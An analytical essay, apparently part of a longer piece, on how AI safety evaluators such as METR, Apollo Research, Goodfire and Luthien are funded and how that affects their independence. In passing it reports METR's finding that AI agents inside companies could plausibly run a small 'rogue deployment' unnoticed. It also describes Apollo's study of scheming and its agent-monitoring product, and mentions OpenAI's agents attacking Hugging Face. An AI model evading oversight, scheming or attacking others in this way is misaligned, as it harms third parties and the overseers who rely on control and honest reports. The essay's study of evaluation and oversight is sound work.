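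METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier appeal for money in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR would take donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a leading AI company.

METR relies on donors, but it is not small by the standards of its field. It received $13.6 million in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The commitments may cover several years, but they exceed the $40 million that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced the same month. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR struggled to hire enough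 researchers despite the money it had raised. Manifund may therefore be right that shares help with recruitment, although METR could also be struggling because few people have the skills it needs.

METR's research has changed considerably without any investors. It began by measuring what AI agents could do on a computer, and later also studied whether they might take actions that nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR added regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. The first, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

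METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mostly benefits the public, so it would have been hard to sell. Refusing payment removed one source of pressure on METR, but it still needed the four companies to cooperate and to invite it back. METR acknowledged in the report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected how it ran the project. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", and some supporting details were removed from the report without an explicit note.

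### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo launched as a non-profit project under the charity Rethink Priorities. It said that ideally donors or governments would pay for all its work, so that its financial incentives matched its safety goals. It was considering becoming a public benefit corporation that sold audits or research tools, but warned that trying to maximise profit from these would create "obvious perverse incentives".

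Apollo Research had paying customers before it took on investors. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before Apollo stopped being a non-profit, stated that it generally asked the organisations it worked for to pay a fair market price. Apollo refused any payment that depended on its findings, and any grants or investments from companies it evaluated. A non-profit evaluator can therefore also face the usual conflict of interest between pleasing a paying client and reporting bad news.

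In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a PBC. It had seen demand for its work grow quickly and thought it could not meet that demand as a non-profit. It also thought safety research had to grow much larger to deal with the risks. It raised a first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products.

Apollo's new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a value set by an outside firm. OpenAI's critics had complained that its charity gave up valuable rights without a proper assessment. Apollo also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows to that size, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. These directors would hold one seat out of three or two out of six,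 so the others could outvote them if the board decides by simple majority.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new team for monitoring AI coding agents, with a product called Watcher that blocks harmful actions or flags them for review. Apollo almost certainly formed the team because of the investment, which it had raised to build products. Watcher's customers are multinational businesses and fast-growing companies that build agents. They have more reason to pay for software that stops an agent from leaking a password than for research on deception by models that do not exist yet.

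Apollo's researchers had also shifted from testing current models for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to studying how scheming arises in training. Apollo said it did this because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. If customers had been steering the research, Apollo would more likely have concentrated on the tests that AI companies were already buying. But understanding scheming better could also help Apollo sell monitors, so the reason for the shift is uncertain. Staffing figures for each subject before and after the investment would be better evidence than Apollo's explanation alone.

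Apollo still funds its policy work and some of its research with donations, and a separate team develops the product. This arrangement is close to the kind of spin-off that Yudkowsky allowed in 2002. It may work as long as the researchers keep their budget when sales are poor.

### Goodfire and Luthien

The company Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which help researchers see how a model produces its answers. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four outside organisations to assess its systems: Goodfire, METR, Apollo and the research group Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help to debug them. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for the findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

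In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good independently. At $5 billion, an employee with 0.1% of the shares would have received $5 million. Goodfire's refusal is good evidence that money was not its only aim. But people who might one day sell their company to OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody asks them to soften a finding.

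Because Goodfire was already selling tools to AI developers, outsiders can't easily tell which parts of its research agenda came from scientific interest and which from customer demand. The same tools can make a model both safer and a better product, so either motive may lead to the same project.

Luthien (2026), a much smaller group that works on AI coding agents, explained its move from non-profit to PBC more bluntly. It had joined a start-up accelerator (a short training programme for new companies) that backed only for-profits. It also found grants too slow for a fast-moving market, and was still waiting for the US tax authorities to let it receive tax-deductible donations.

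Luthien's safeguards were less complete than Apollo's. Its charter allows for a director chosen by an outside guardian of the mission, but the founders had put off the appointment and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes. If all other shares carry one vote each, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. As at Anthropic, this protects much better against investors than against the founders' own mistakes.

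| | Legal form | Main sources of money | Change in its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donors and a small government contract | From testing models' abilities to assessing whole companies, without investors |
| Apollo Research | Non-profit project, then a PBC from 2026 | Investors, customers and some donors | A monitoring product, funded by investors; more basic research, cause uncertain |
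| Goodfire | Company | Sales of interpretability tools | Commercial and scientific causes hard to separate |
| Luthien | Non-profit, then a PBC from 2026 | Grants, then a start-up accelerator | More urgency about shipping products |

Some organisations stay non-profit while taking money from both donors and customers. According to *Support us*, Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with governments and AI companies, including Google. Such a non-profit can get some of the feedback Manifund wants without having investors, though it still has to manage conflicts with its customers.

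### Who should pay an evaluator?

The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The company first chose Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments.

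On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They said AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Apollo's policy clearly meets the last condition. The second would be harder to meet if Apollo sold Watcher to a company it also evaluated. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it also has a reason to want the public to trust AI products.

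Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need to know what will happen if they publish an unfavourable report. "Is my business going to dry up?" he asked. An evaluator with one large client has far more to lose from such a report than one with fifty, even if its contract forbids tying payment to its findings.

Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license evaluators. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that without government oversight, evaluators will start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. California passed two laws in 2026 that move towards licensing, and a similar proposal is before Congress. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but it does not remove the conflict of interest if each AI company can still pick the most lenient one. A shared fund would help more, especially if somebody other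 than the tested company chose the evaluator.

Even then, evaluators need access. Altman had promised them access like an employee's, but the terms OpenAI announced in November were much narrower:

- METR will look at a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, though it had proposed a broader survey.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
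- Transluce has six weeks, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each assessor and choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

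Donor funding cannot remove these restrictions, but it lets an evaluator refuse a bad agreement and still pay its staff. An evaluator that depends on income from the contract is less able to refuse.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, METR helped to investigate without taking payment. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. This supports Apollo's view that the field needs to be much larger, but a bigger team would also have needed more time at OpenAI.

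### Donors who own AI shares

Donors can also create this conflict of interest. David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR bans donations from employees of AI companies, but many investors are not employees. Some of METR's funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

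Much larger sums may follow. In September 2025, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the OpenAI non-profit's stake in its company would exceed $100 billion. By the trial in May 2026, the stake was worth about $200 billion. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity add about $120 billion.

These figures are share values, not grants, and much of the money may go to other causes. But 0.1% of the combined $320 billion would be $320 million, four and a half times what METR raised in its record six months. Manifund's forecast of a hundredfold increase depends largely on wealth like this.

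A donor might own $1 billion of shares in an AI company and give $10 million a year to a group that tests the company's models. If the group publishes a report that lowers the share price by 2%, the donor loses $20 million, twice the annual gift. The donor therefore has the same financial reason as any other shareholder to hope for a favourable report.

Donors still differ from investors because they don't need the group they fund to make a profit. Tallinn gives money because he thinks AI might kill people, and he may well want a damaging report published even if it costs him millions. But a charity's staff can't be sure how a donor will react, so they may become more cautious without anyone asking them to.

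The OpenAI Foundation is a special case because it also controls OpenAI. If it paid METR to test OpenAI's models, METR would be evaluating a company controlled by its funder. The foundation could more safely pay for research that does not evaluate OpenAI, or give money to a fund run by someone else.

Donors' reliance on AI shares also creates a problem for the whole field. If safety researchers persuaded governments to stop the training of more powerful models, AI shares would probably fall and the researchers' funding would shrink. Even a group with no investors or customers could therefore be better off financially if the companies it worried about kept growing. Donors can avoid much of this problem by selling their shares and then giving several years of funding at once.
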